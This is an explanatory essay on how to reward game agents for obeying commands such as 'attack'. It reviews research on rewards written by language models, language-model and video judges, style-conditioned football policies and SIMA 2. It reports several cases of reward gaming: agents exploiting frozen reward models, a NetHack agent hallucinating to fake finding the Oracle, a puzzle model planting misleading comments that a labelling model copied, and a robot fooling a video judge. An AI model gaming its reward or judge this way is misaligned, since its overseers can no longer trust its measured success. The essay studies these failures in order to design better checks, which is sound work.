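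A research project can manage a few hundred hours of human work. The organisers of the 2022 BASALT contest, for example, released more than 600 hours of demonstrations. But people have to keep judging while the agent trains, because agents exploited the frozen reward models, and a designer who changes the game may have to restart the judging. Language models might do some of the judging if their answers match those of players.

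The expense is easiest to justify for an agent that already plays well, as in Microsoft's experiment. A designer could start from RED, collect positions in which two armies are about to meet, and have people compare RED's responses to "attack". None of the researchers who tested these methods has done this for commands in a strategy game. A few hundred comparisons would be a cheap way to find out whether players agree on what a good attack looks like before anyone trains an agent on their answers.

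## Can a language model write the reward or judge the behaviour?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including many descriptions of games and battles, so they contain a lot of information about what people usually mean by "attack". A designer could therefore have a language model write the reward function as code, or compare two pieces of play in place of a human judge. She could also show footage to a vision-language model and have it score how well the play matches the command.

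### Writing the reward as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. Their program repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that list the available variables. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. The program trains a separate agent on each one.
3. A fitness function, which the researchers supply, scores how well each agent does the task.
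4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how each part of it changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each run lasted five rounds. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

Step 3 is the obstacle for "attack" because it needs a fitness function. This function can be as crude as a yes-or-no check on whether the robot succeeded, but a designer who had one for "attack" would already have the missing test. Eureka takes a correct measure that is hard to learn from and finds a reward that is easier to learn from. In MiniRTS, that would help an agent win the game but not obey commands.

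*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fitness function with a person. In each of five rounds, the model writes six reward functions, and the person watches videos of the six resulting agents and picks the best and the worst. The whole process takes 49 comparisons. When a program made the choices instead of a person, the method did at least as well on all nine tasks as older preference-learning methods did with 15,000 comparisons.

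Yu and colleagues also tried to make a simulated figure "jump like a real human". The most common result was a figure that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so a simple height test would have accepted it. But the volunteer judging the videos chose a figure that tried to jump with both legs and never got off the ground. Later rounds turned this attempt into a proper jump with bent knees, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred it to the best jump produced without feedback. A person can recognise a promising attempt that fails the obvious test, which would be useful when training an agent to follow a command like "attack".

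Yu and colleagues argue that it is much easier to tell whether an agent has followed an instruction than to write a reward for following it. But people couldn't tell from the videos whether a robot dog was obeying random commands, so Yu and colleagues dropped that task from their human trials. Xu and colleagues' students seem to have had similar trouble with MiniRTS.

### Choosing a subtask and carrying it out

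Reward code for a long task can get complicated. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by splitting the task into short, simple subtasks. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, also use subtasks, but they have the language model write two kinds of reward:

- The high-level reward, *R*ₕ(*o*⁻, *s*, *o*), scores the choice of subtask *o* in state *s* when the previous subtask was *o*⁻.
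- The low-level reward, *R*ₗ(*s*, *o*, *a*), scores action *a* in state *s* while the agent is working on subtask *o*.

The previous subtask *o*⁻ gives the high-level reward a small memory, much like the internal state of a reward machine. An ordinary "flat" reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), has no such memory. If a player wants raids to alternate between the two banks of the river, the high-level reward can give 1 for "raid right" and 0 for "raid left" after a raid on the left. The low-level reward can penalise going near a guard tower during a raid but not during a retreat.

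Qian and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a household environment, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and stay away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each method. The table shows how many of the resulting agents achieved the best possible combined score for the task and the instructions.

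| Environment | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages leave out every reward whose agent failed to complete the task. The Kitchen figures are consistent with 1 agent out of 10 for flat rewards and 13 out of 14 for separate ones, or about 4% and 54% of all 24 candidates. Separate rewards still have a large advantage, but the designer would have to discard nearly half of them.

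Kitchen is the most informative case because a flat reward could in principle express the chopping order. But that reward would have to detect from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, and only one candidate did so correctly. With separate rewards, the model could refer to the subtask "chop onion". People rated how well the agents kept to the order at 4.47 out of 5 with separate rewards and 1.70 with flat ones.

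A designer could give a MiniRTS agent subtasks such as "gather the army", "advance" and "besiege". But Qian and colleagues supplied the list of subtasks, a reward for completing each one and a reward for the whole task, so what counted as chopping an onion was already defined.

### An "attack" reward with the blanks filled in

A language model could easily write something plausible for "attack". Here is an invented example:

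- +1 for each enemy unit killed
- +5 for destroying the enemy's town hall
- −0.5 for each of the player's own units lost
- +0.02 for each cell the army moves towards the nearest visible enemy

This reward improves on the earlier damage test because finishing off the dying swordsman now earns a full point. Both the ride south and the siege of the town hall can score well. But the numbers set trade-offs that the player didn't specify. The −0.5, for example, means that losing two units cancels out killing one, and another player might disagree with that. The last line also isn't potential-based, so the army can pace back and forth and earn as much as it would for a kill once its forward steps add up to 50 cells.

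Describing the goal in more detail may not be enough to fix such a reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and driving on a highway. They had a true reward for each task, so they could check how well Gemini's reward ranked different outcomes. Gemini's rewards often ranked outcomes no better when it was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward than when it was given no description.

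Their own method uses language models to choose a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown. It then collects comparisons between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, and fits a weight to each feature. The resulting rewards were much closer to the true ones. A MiniRTS player could make such comparisons before a game, for example by choosing between killing five units while losing four and killing two while losing none. This would replace the model's guess about acceptable losses with the player's own answer.

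### Comparing messages in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model as the judge in the dungeon game NetHack. The game describes many events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Their method, also called Motif, has three stages:

1. The language model Llama 2 reads pairs of messages taken from recorded games and picks the better one, or neither.
2. A smaller network learns a reward from these choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for human judges.
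3. A new agent trains on this reward, either alone or added to a reward from the game.

The language model doesn't play the game or watch the agent during training, so the method takes little compute to run. An agent trained only on the learned reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The first agent killed more monsters and survived longer, while the score-trained agent rushed down to levels it wasn't ready for.

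Some of the messages that earned the most reward, such as the one about the door, describe steps toward a goal rather than the goal itself. The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent settled on the top rung, is a similar case. Klissarov and colleagues reduce the reward for a message each time it reappears in a game. If the reward is divided by the number of appearances, the tenth opened door earns a tenth as much as the first, so the agent has little reason to keep opening doors.

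One of their experiments used an instruction quite close to the command "attack". They added "Prefer agents that engage in combat" to the language model's instructions, and the resulting agent killed 150% more monsters than one trained with neutral instructions. So a short phrase in ordinary English can make an agent much more aggressive without a handwritten reward. However, the phrase was fixed for a whole training run rather than given as a command during play.

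The messages with the highest reward for this aggressive agent included "You hit the newt" and "You miss the newt". Rewarding both is reasonable if the goal is to engage in combat, since a missed blow is still an attack, but it shows that the reward depends little on how well the agent fights.

### How an agent hallucinated the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also gave agents the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The game environment pays 50 points when the agent reaches her. No earlier method had made real progress on this without human demonstrations, but an agent trained on both Motif's reward and the 50 points succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40%.)

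The agent almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, then killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. While a player hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures. The agent stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle, which the environment recorded as a success.

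The environment's own success test counted a monster as the Oracle because it checked whether a character near the agent looked like her. The language model's reward didn't cause that error, but it taught the agent to survive long enough to find the trick, which an agent trained on the 50 points alone never found. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that seem harmless separately led to bad behaviour together.

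The result also depended on the exact wording of the instructions to the language model. With a reworded version that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the test so that success didn't count during hallucinations, Motif still performed well, though it succeeded less often than before. *MaestroMotif* (2024), later work on NetHack, instead set the task of reaching Delphi, where the Oracle lives.

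If a designer combined a language model's reward with a handwritten test for "attack", the reward could likewise help the agent find the mistakes in the test.

### Judges that pick the wrong side

Language models can also make this mistake. In a system described by Dharna and colleagues, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills the code didn't use, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments. A MiniRTS agent can't write comments, but if the judge reads a summary that counts attack actions, the agent can inflate the count with pointless attacks.

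Stronger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, tested judges on Freeciv, an empire-building game in which investments can take many turns to pay off. They collected "scoreboard traps", pairs of positions in which the one with the higher current score went on to do worse. To find out which position was better, they had the game's built-in players continue from each one several times and averaged the final scores.

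Five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, were asked which of two positions would turn out better. They were right on only 26% to 34% of the trap pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but on about 80% of the other pairs. This suggests that they mostly favoured whichever side was ahead. Warning them that scores can mislead barely helped.

A small model trained on another model's preferences, as in Motif, made the same mistake and got 39% of the traps right. The same small model got 61% right when trained on the replayed results instead, and the best version reached 77.5%.

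The better judge also helped in training when agents trained on the last 80 turns. They gained 8.9 points with its reward and 5.0 with the final score alone. Over the full 120-turn game, the judge's reward made practically no difference. The best agent trained partly on it finished with 23.4 points, compared with 23.2 for final-score training and 23.3 for current-score training.

This judge predicts scores rather than obedience, but judges of "attack" could make a similar mistake. Ten steps after the command, an army that has stayed at home may look healthier than one in the middle of a good siege. Replaying both positions would show how each turned out, so the judge wouldn't have to predict the outcomes. Freeciv then provides a final score for comparing them, but in MiniRTS the judge would still have to determine whether what happened was an attack.

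### Scoring the footage

Video contains much more information than a line of text. MineCLIP, an early model for scoring game footage, was released in 2022 and learned from Minecraft videos and what people said in them. It measured how closely a clip matched a phrase, and an agent could use that score as its reward during training. Current vision-language models can answer direct questions about a video, such as whether the agent has completed its task.

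The clearest warning about using those answers as a reward comes from robotics rather than games. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge success from video. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

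A judge's error rate can mislead because it is an average over one set of clips, and training changes the clips. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one failed attack in a hundred, and does so whenever the army is standing beside the enemy's town hall. An agent that learns to put its army there every time will raise the error rate from 1% to 100%. Wrongly rejecting some good attacks does less harm, since a good attack still earns more on average than a bad one.

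Gumbsch and colleagues therefore tried to remove the false positives before training. They took a few successful demonstrations, usually three, and cut each one off at every possible point, so that most of the clips showed an unfinished task. A second model then rewrote the instructions to the judge up to 100 times, keeping a new version only if it raised

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

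On a task of moving a can, the judge with its original instructions accepted every success but also 26.1% of the failures, scoring 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instructions, it accepted 68.8% of the successes and no failures, scoring about 1.007. A judge that rejects everything would score 1, almost as high, so the researchers ran the search ten times to avoid getting stuck on instructions that produce such a judge.

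The new instructions described success in detail, including which small misalignments to ignore. Robots trained with them did better in simulation, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as one trained with a handmade success test.

The method relies on a person marking the moment of success in each demonstration. That is easy when the task is putting a lid on a pot, but "attack" has no such moment. The result of zero false positives also applies only to clips cut from good demonstrations, and a trained agent may fail in ways that look nothing like those clips.

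It might be safer to use footage to criticise the reward than to supply it. In *ROOT*, which also concerns robots, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward code and a video model describe what was wrong with the resulting movement. The language model then revised the code. This can catch a four-legged robot that earns a high reward for "trotting" while dragging its hind legs. The agent never trains directly on the video model's descriptions, so it has less opportunity to exploit that model's mistakes.

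People preferred ROOT's results to those of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest improvement. The video ratings look unreliable. One rival method's trot was rated 4.61 out of 5, close to ROOT's 4.67, but the rival scored only 9.8% to ROOT's 86.8% on a simulator measurement that combines speed, balance, smoothness and footfall. The rival's robot may have trotted convincingly at the wrong speed, but a designer who saw only the video ratings would still have thought the two methods nearly equal.

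### What this player means now

A language model can use context to narrow down what a command means. If a player has just ordered three catapults, "attack" probably means a siege, and a model given the earlier commands could infer this. It is much less likely to infer that the player wants to keep his favourite dragon out of danger, unless he has mentioned it.

Every new reward also requires more training, and participants in Yu and colleagues' study had to wait several hours between rounds. A player can't wait that long mid-game, so the designer has to choose the reward beforehand. At that point, the model can estimate what players in general mean by "attack", but not what a particular player will mean.

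She could instead train the agent on several versions of "attack" and have a language model choose between them during play. Nair and Karim (2026) tried something similar in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, using four tactics, each with a handwritten reward. Their small language model responded to the state of the battle rather than a player's orders, and it chose "Surround" 83.8% of the time.

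## Can an agent follow commands without a reward for each command?

A designer can extend Nair and Karim's approach by training one policy to play in a range of styles and using the player's command to select one. Because the training rewards are for the styles, the designer doesn't have to determine whether the agent obeyed "attack".

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, built an agent of this kind at the games company Tencent. They wanted simulated football teams to follow tactical instructions, and they faced the same obstacle as Xu and colleagues, because there is no clear rule for judging whether a team has carried out such an instruction.

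### Ten settings for a football team

The game is five-a-side football in Google Research Football, an open-source simulator. The policy controls four players, and a built-in program controls the goalkeeper. Sun and colleagues wrote a reward for each of ten behaviours: winning, scoring, avoiding conceding, holding the ball, having possession, passing, spacing, formation, type of shot and way of moving.

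Each behaviour has a setting called a style parameter. Eight of the settings range from 0 to 1, while the shot and movement settings are on-off switches. Most settings work like weights on the rewards. The spacing and formation settings seem to fix targets instead, with spacing going from compact at 0 to spread out at 1, and formation from deep to advanced.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each match, a program draws a value for every setting.
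2. The settings determine how much each behaviour earns during that match.
3. The policy receives the list of settings, ω, along with the state of the match, and picks its actions from π(*a* | *s*, ω).
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward under those settings.

The policy needs ω as an input so that it can learn to play differently in identical positions. Otherwise, it would have to learn one compromise style for all the rewards it might receive. After training, a separate language module turns an instruction into settings for ω, and the policy plays accordingly.

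### "All-out attack" and "park the bus"

Two of the tactics in the study are near opposites. In an all-out attack, the whole team goes forward and accepts the risk of conceding a goal. "Park the bus" is football slang for crowding the team in front of its own goal.

In Sun and colleagues' labels, "all-out attack" has high settings for winning and scoring and a lower one for not conceding. "Park the bus" has very low settings for winning and scoring and an extremely high one for not conceding. The table applies invented weights of this kind to two drawn matches, one open and one cautious.

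| Tactic | Reward per goal scored | Penalty per goal conceded | Total for a 4–4 draw | Total for a 1–1 draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Park the bus | 0.1 | 1.0 | −3.6 | −0.9 |

Both matches have the same result, so a reward for winning couldn't distinguish them. With these weights, the open match gets more reward under "all-out attack" and the cautious match gets more under "park the bus". An agent can learn both styles by practising with both sets of weights.

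Sun and colleagues tested what each setting does by running 1,000 matches at each of its extremes while keeping the other settings at a baseline. Because only one setting differs, this works much like an intervention test.

| Setting | Average per match | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Goals scored | 1.39 | 3.55 |
| Avoiding conceding | Goals conceded | 10.91 | 1.02 |
| Passing | Passes | 131 | 150 |
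| Spacing | Spacing between players | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Winning | Proportion of matches won | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Having possession | Times the team gained the ball | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Most settings clearly had the intended effect. In a further test of four of them, the behaviour changed almost linearly as the setting rose in steps of 0.05, so a player could ask for slightly more attacking as well as for all or none.

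The setting for winning had little effect, probably because the baseline still rewarded scoring and penalised conceding. The possession setting moved its count slightly in the wrong direction, but the team also lost the ball less often and held it more, which may be what that reward was meant to encourage.

The settings also interact. The most compact spacing produced 163 passes a match, more than the maximum passing setting did, because short passes are easier. A designer who wants more passing may therefore get it by making the spacing more compact.

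The formation setting is the closest here to a needless "retreat" command. With formation at 0, the team stayed deep in its own half and won only 28% of its matches, versus about 50% under most other settings. It followed the setting even though doing so made it win less often, which is how Xu and colleagues want an agent to treat a bad order.

### Which styles to practise

Even if every setting had only two values, ten settings would give 1,024 combinations, and many of them don't produce a recognisable style. Sun and colleagues therefore draw some values more often than others. Their sampling method measures the policy's entropy, meaning how evenly it spreads its choices among actions, at each value of a setting. It then draws each value with probability proportional to

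exp(*H*ₘₐₓ − *H*),

where *H* is the entropy at that value and *H*ₘₐₓ is the highest entropy at any value of the same setting. If the entropy is lower by 1 at a formation of 0.9 than at 0.5, the program draws 0.9 about 2.7 times as often. The idea is that low entropy is a sign of a definite style that the agent is succeeding in learning.

The average return across styles was 3.50 with this method and 1.81 with uniform sampling, where the program drew every value equally often. A third method, which favours settings where the agent already earns a lot, reached 1.87. The new method also produced stronger teams, with a rating of 1142 against 1029 for uniform sampling. That difference corresponds to an expected score of about 66% in a match between the two, counting a draw as half a win.

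The figure of 3.50 is the reward the agent received from the terms that Sun and colleagues had written, so it shows that the agent got better at doing what those terms rewarded. The agent received no instructions, so the figure does not measure how well it obeys them.

The sampling method used by Sun and colleagues may also be poorly suited to training strict obedience. For scoring, conceding and formation, it tended to draw high values more often, and they note that it favours styles associated with winning. An agent trained this way gets less practice at the styles it would need to carry out an order that hurts the team's chances of winning.

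### From a sentence to ten numbers

The language module, called the style interpreter, uses a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model converts the instruction into a list of numbers, and a further network turns this into a first guess *Yᵢ* for each setting *i*. The same language model reads a fixed description of each behaviour, from which another network produces a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ. The final setting is

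γᵢ*Yᵢ* + βᵢ.

The module learned from about 8,600 instructions, roughly 1,400 for each of six tactics. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and people checked that they fitted the tactics. Labelling them with settings took three stages:

1. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rated how strongly each instruction called for each behaviour, and a program mapped the ratings to settings.
2. GPT-4 checked the settings and had unreasonable ones regenerated.
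3. Human experts reviewed a random 10% of the labels, plus all the regenerated ones.

The interpreter's mean absolute error was 0.671 on instructions kept out of training, compared with 0.751 to 0.992 for three earlier designs. A language model six times the size reduced the error to 0.629 but took 0.79 seconds per instruction instead of 0.09.

It is hard to tell whether 0.671 is good, because Sun and colleagues don't state the scale. The true settings lie between 0 and 1, so a program that always answered 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5. If 0.671 is the average error per setting on that scale, the interpreter is worse than this program. If it is the total over ten settings, the average error is about 0.07, which would be very good. We can use the numbers to rank the designs, but not to judge how closely the interpreter matches the labels.

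Even a perfect match would only show that the interpreter agreed with DeepSeek-R1. The test instructions also came from the same six tactics as the training instructions, so an interpreter that only recognised the tactic and returned its typical settings might do nearly as well.

### Six tactics on the pitch

The final test put the parts together. For each tactic, Sun and colleagues took 30 instructions and played ten matches with each, 1,800 in all, against opponents with random settings. They say that predefined rules can't practically determine whether a team carried out such an instruction, so they looked at match statistics:

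- "Positive attack" and "all-out attack" led to more goals and shots than "balanced play". "All-out attack" won less often than "positive attack" because the team conceded more.
- "Counter attack" produced a deeper formation, with a larger gap between forwards and defenders, and more draws.
- "Park the bus" produced compact spacing and a very high proportion of draws.
- "Tiki-taka", a style built on short passes, had the most possession and the most attempted passes.

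A football fan would recognise these patterns, and they differ in the right directions, but the check is partly circular. The labels for "tiki-taka" contain the highest settings for possession and passing, the agent earns reward for both, and the evidence that it plays tiki-taka is that it does a lot of both. This confirms that the system can turn a sentence into the behaviour its labels describe. It doesn't show whether a coach would call the result tiki-taka, and the study didn't have people judge the matches.

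Sun and colleagues also replaced their interpreter with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the teams behaved much the same. Claude's settings for "positive attack" were rather cautious, and Llama's "tiki-taka" team passed more. They rated the teams from their own interpreter as closest in style, though these won less often than most of the others. All three replacement models date from 2024, so turning a sentence into settings is unlikely to be the hard part for a current model.

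### What the designer still has to decide

Most of the difficulty has moved to other steps. Sun and colleagues don't need a test for "park the bus", but they had to pick ten behaviours, write a reward for each, and get labels for what every tactic means.

The rewards are easier to get right than the labels because a program can count goals and passes. A designer can raise a setting, check whether the count changes, and fix the reward if it doesn't. She can't check the labels this way because nothing in the game shows whether "park the bus" calls for a scoring weight of 0.1 or 0.3, and a reasonable coach could choose either.

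Some instructions also have no equivalent in the settings. None of the ten behaviours lets a player ask for an attack down the left wing. A counterattack requires a change of style when the team wins the ball, but the settings stay the same until the next instruction, so the policy has to determine the timing.

The method still has an advantage over a reward for "attack", because the command's meaning is defined outside the trained policy. If a player finds the agent's attacks too reckless, the designer can immediately change the numbers that define the command. Changing a reward function would require training the agent again.

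In MiniRTS, she might write settings for killing enemy units, damaging buildings, avoiding losses and staying close to the enemy's base. "Attack" would then mean high values for every setting except avoiding losses. This would determine how many losses are acceptable and partly determine the target, but not the route. The agent could also still hack each of the rewards.

### Labels written after the fact

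An agent can also learn to follow commands without a reward for each one by imitating recorded play. People can watch what a player did and write an instruction that the behaviour would have fulfilled, so that each recording shows the agent how to carry out its instruction. In 2023 Lifshitz and colleagues presented STEVE-1, an early agent that followed short text instructions in Minecraft. Google DeepMind has since trained agents on labelled play from many games at once.

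The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describes an agent built on a small version of the company's Gemini model. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Most of its training data are recordings of people playing, which the team collected in two ways:

- One person plays freely and later describes what they did. This gives varied, natural play, but the team points out that the descriptions aren't causally tied to what the player intended.
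- One person, the "setter", watches and gives live instructions to another, the "solver", who plays. The instruction always comes before the behaviour.

The second arrangement closely resembles the commander and executor in Hu and colleagues' MiniRTS records. The first can go wrong with commands such as "attack", because its descriptions are written after play. If a MiniRTS player ran into three swordmen while retreating and fought them off, the description might call this an attack. These descriptions also can't show a player obeying an order against their own judgement, because nobody gave an order. An agent that learned only from such data would never see a player retreat needlessly because they were told to.

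After learning by imitation, SIMA 2 trains by reinforcement learning on tasks that each consist of a saved position, an instruction and a program that checks for success. So the SIMA Team rewards the agent for following instructions, but only when a program can check whether it succeeded.

The tests are similar. Depending on the game, a program reads the game's data or the text on the screen. When a program can't use either to judge a task, five people rate each video, because raters don't always agree. Some of the automatic tests require the on-screen text to stay for several seconds, or limit how much the agent may do after finishing. These rules make accidental success less likely. They also test whether the agent knows when it is done, which is one of the things the command "attack" doesn't specify.

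SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to human players, but combat was among its weaker skills. The instructions were more concrete than "attack". Combat examples include "defeat a greyling" (a monster in the game Valheim) and "hunt a deer", which both end with a dead target. The first SIMA's skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder", were even simpler, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

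SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which lets it handle indirect wording. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red house. That command is harder to interpret than "go to the red house", but it has the same exact end state. SIMA 2 can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous, which is more useful for a command like "attack". The SIMA Team mentions this ability but doesn't measure how well it works, and a player in the middle of a battle may not have time to answer.

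### Gemini sets the tasks and marks them

To train SIMA 2 in games for which it has no recordings, the SIMA Team had one Gemini model propose tasks and another score videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. The scoring rules cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the rules until the scores agreed with a small set of human preferences, and counted a score of 50 or more as success.

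In the Viking survival game ASKA, SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it succeeded on all of them and scored higher on average than experienced players.

The same Gemini judge scored the agent both in training and in these results, so some of the improvement could come from behaviour that earns high scores without completing the task. A second experiment gives better evidence. After training on tasks Gemini had proposed, the agent got much further through the game when people gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour. The tasks were again concrete, such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire", and Gemini may still be unable to judge more abstract tasks, such as attacking well.

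SIMA 2 doesn't seem to have a successor yet. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents it as Google DeepMind's general game agent and announces research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which planning can stretch over months.

### Language models in command

A general language model already follows instructions, so a designer could have it play the game, or direct a program that plays, without any training in that game. But understanding an instruction isn't enough to carry it out. When the SIMA Team gave two ordinary Gemini models control of the keyboard and mouse, the models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the training games. More successful systems have the language model make decisions and leave the fast movements to a program.

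*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows commands in StarCraft II without a reward for each one. The player speaks to a language model, which changes the settings of a handwritten program that controls the army. In one example, the player says "I want to play a sky army style" and the model suggests two types of flying unit. The system applies a change only after the player approves it, so the player can reject a misreading before it does any harm. This approval step is a sensible substitute for testing whether the agent obeys, but it takes time and covers only the plan, so the player still has to watch how the army carries it out.

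Twelve people, from novices to grandmasters, each played three games with the system and three without. The researchers themselves rated how well the system followed instructions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means it understood perfectly and adjusted accordingly. The language model can only adjust behaviour that is already in the handwritten program, which limits what the player can order.

In Tian, Zhang and colleagues' *STRATA* (2026), language models both give and receive the orders. One model plans the strategy for the real-time strategy game Red Alert, a second runs construction and production, and a third commands the units. The models run at different speeds, so the units can keep acting while the first model plans. The orders are fairly abstract. If the order is to protect the base, for example, the third model chooses whether to defend, gather or counterattack.

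Another model reviews each game and writes notes for the strategist. In a fixed scenario, these notes raised the win rate from 30% to 100%. The agent played better, but as with RED, this result doesn't measure how well it follows commands.

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) set the longest task of this kind so far in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They gave four agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents divided the work among themselves and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, on Easy difficulty and without human intervention.

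| System | Source of obedience | Judge of success | Example of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Rewards for ten behaviours and labelled settings | The researchers, from match statistics | "Park the bus" |
| SIMA 2 | Labelled human play, then checkable tasks | Programs, human raters or Gemini | "Hunt a deer" |
| Ma, Xu and colleagues | The language model's general training | The researchers, from 1 to 5 | "I want to play a sky army style" |
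| Tian and colleagues | The language models' general training | The game, by who wins | Protect the base |
| Faldor and colleagues | The language model's general training | The game, when the dragon dies | Defeat the Ender Dragon |

In these systems, the most reliable checks are for orders with an exact end state. Checks for more abstract orders depend on the researchers' interpretation of the results, or on a win rate, which doesn't measure whether the agent obeyed.

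"Defeat the Ender Dragon" is an extreme case. Carrying it out took more than a day and thousands of dependent steps, but success was easy to check because the dragon is either dead or alive. The command left almost everything else unspecified, including how many losses were acceptable. The agents died 605 times along the way, and the run would have counted as a success under the game's test regardless of the number of deaths.
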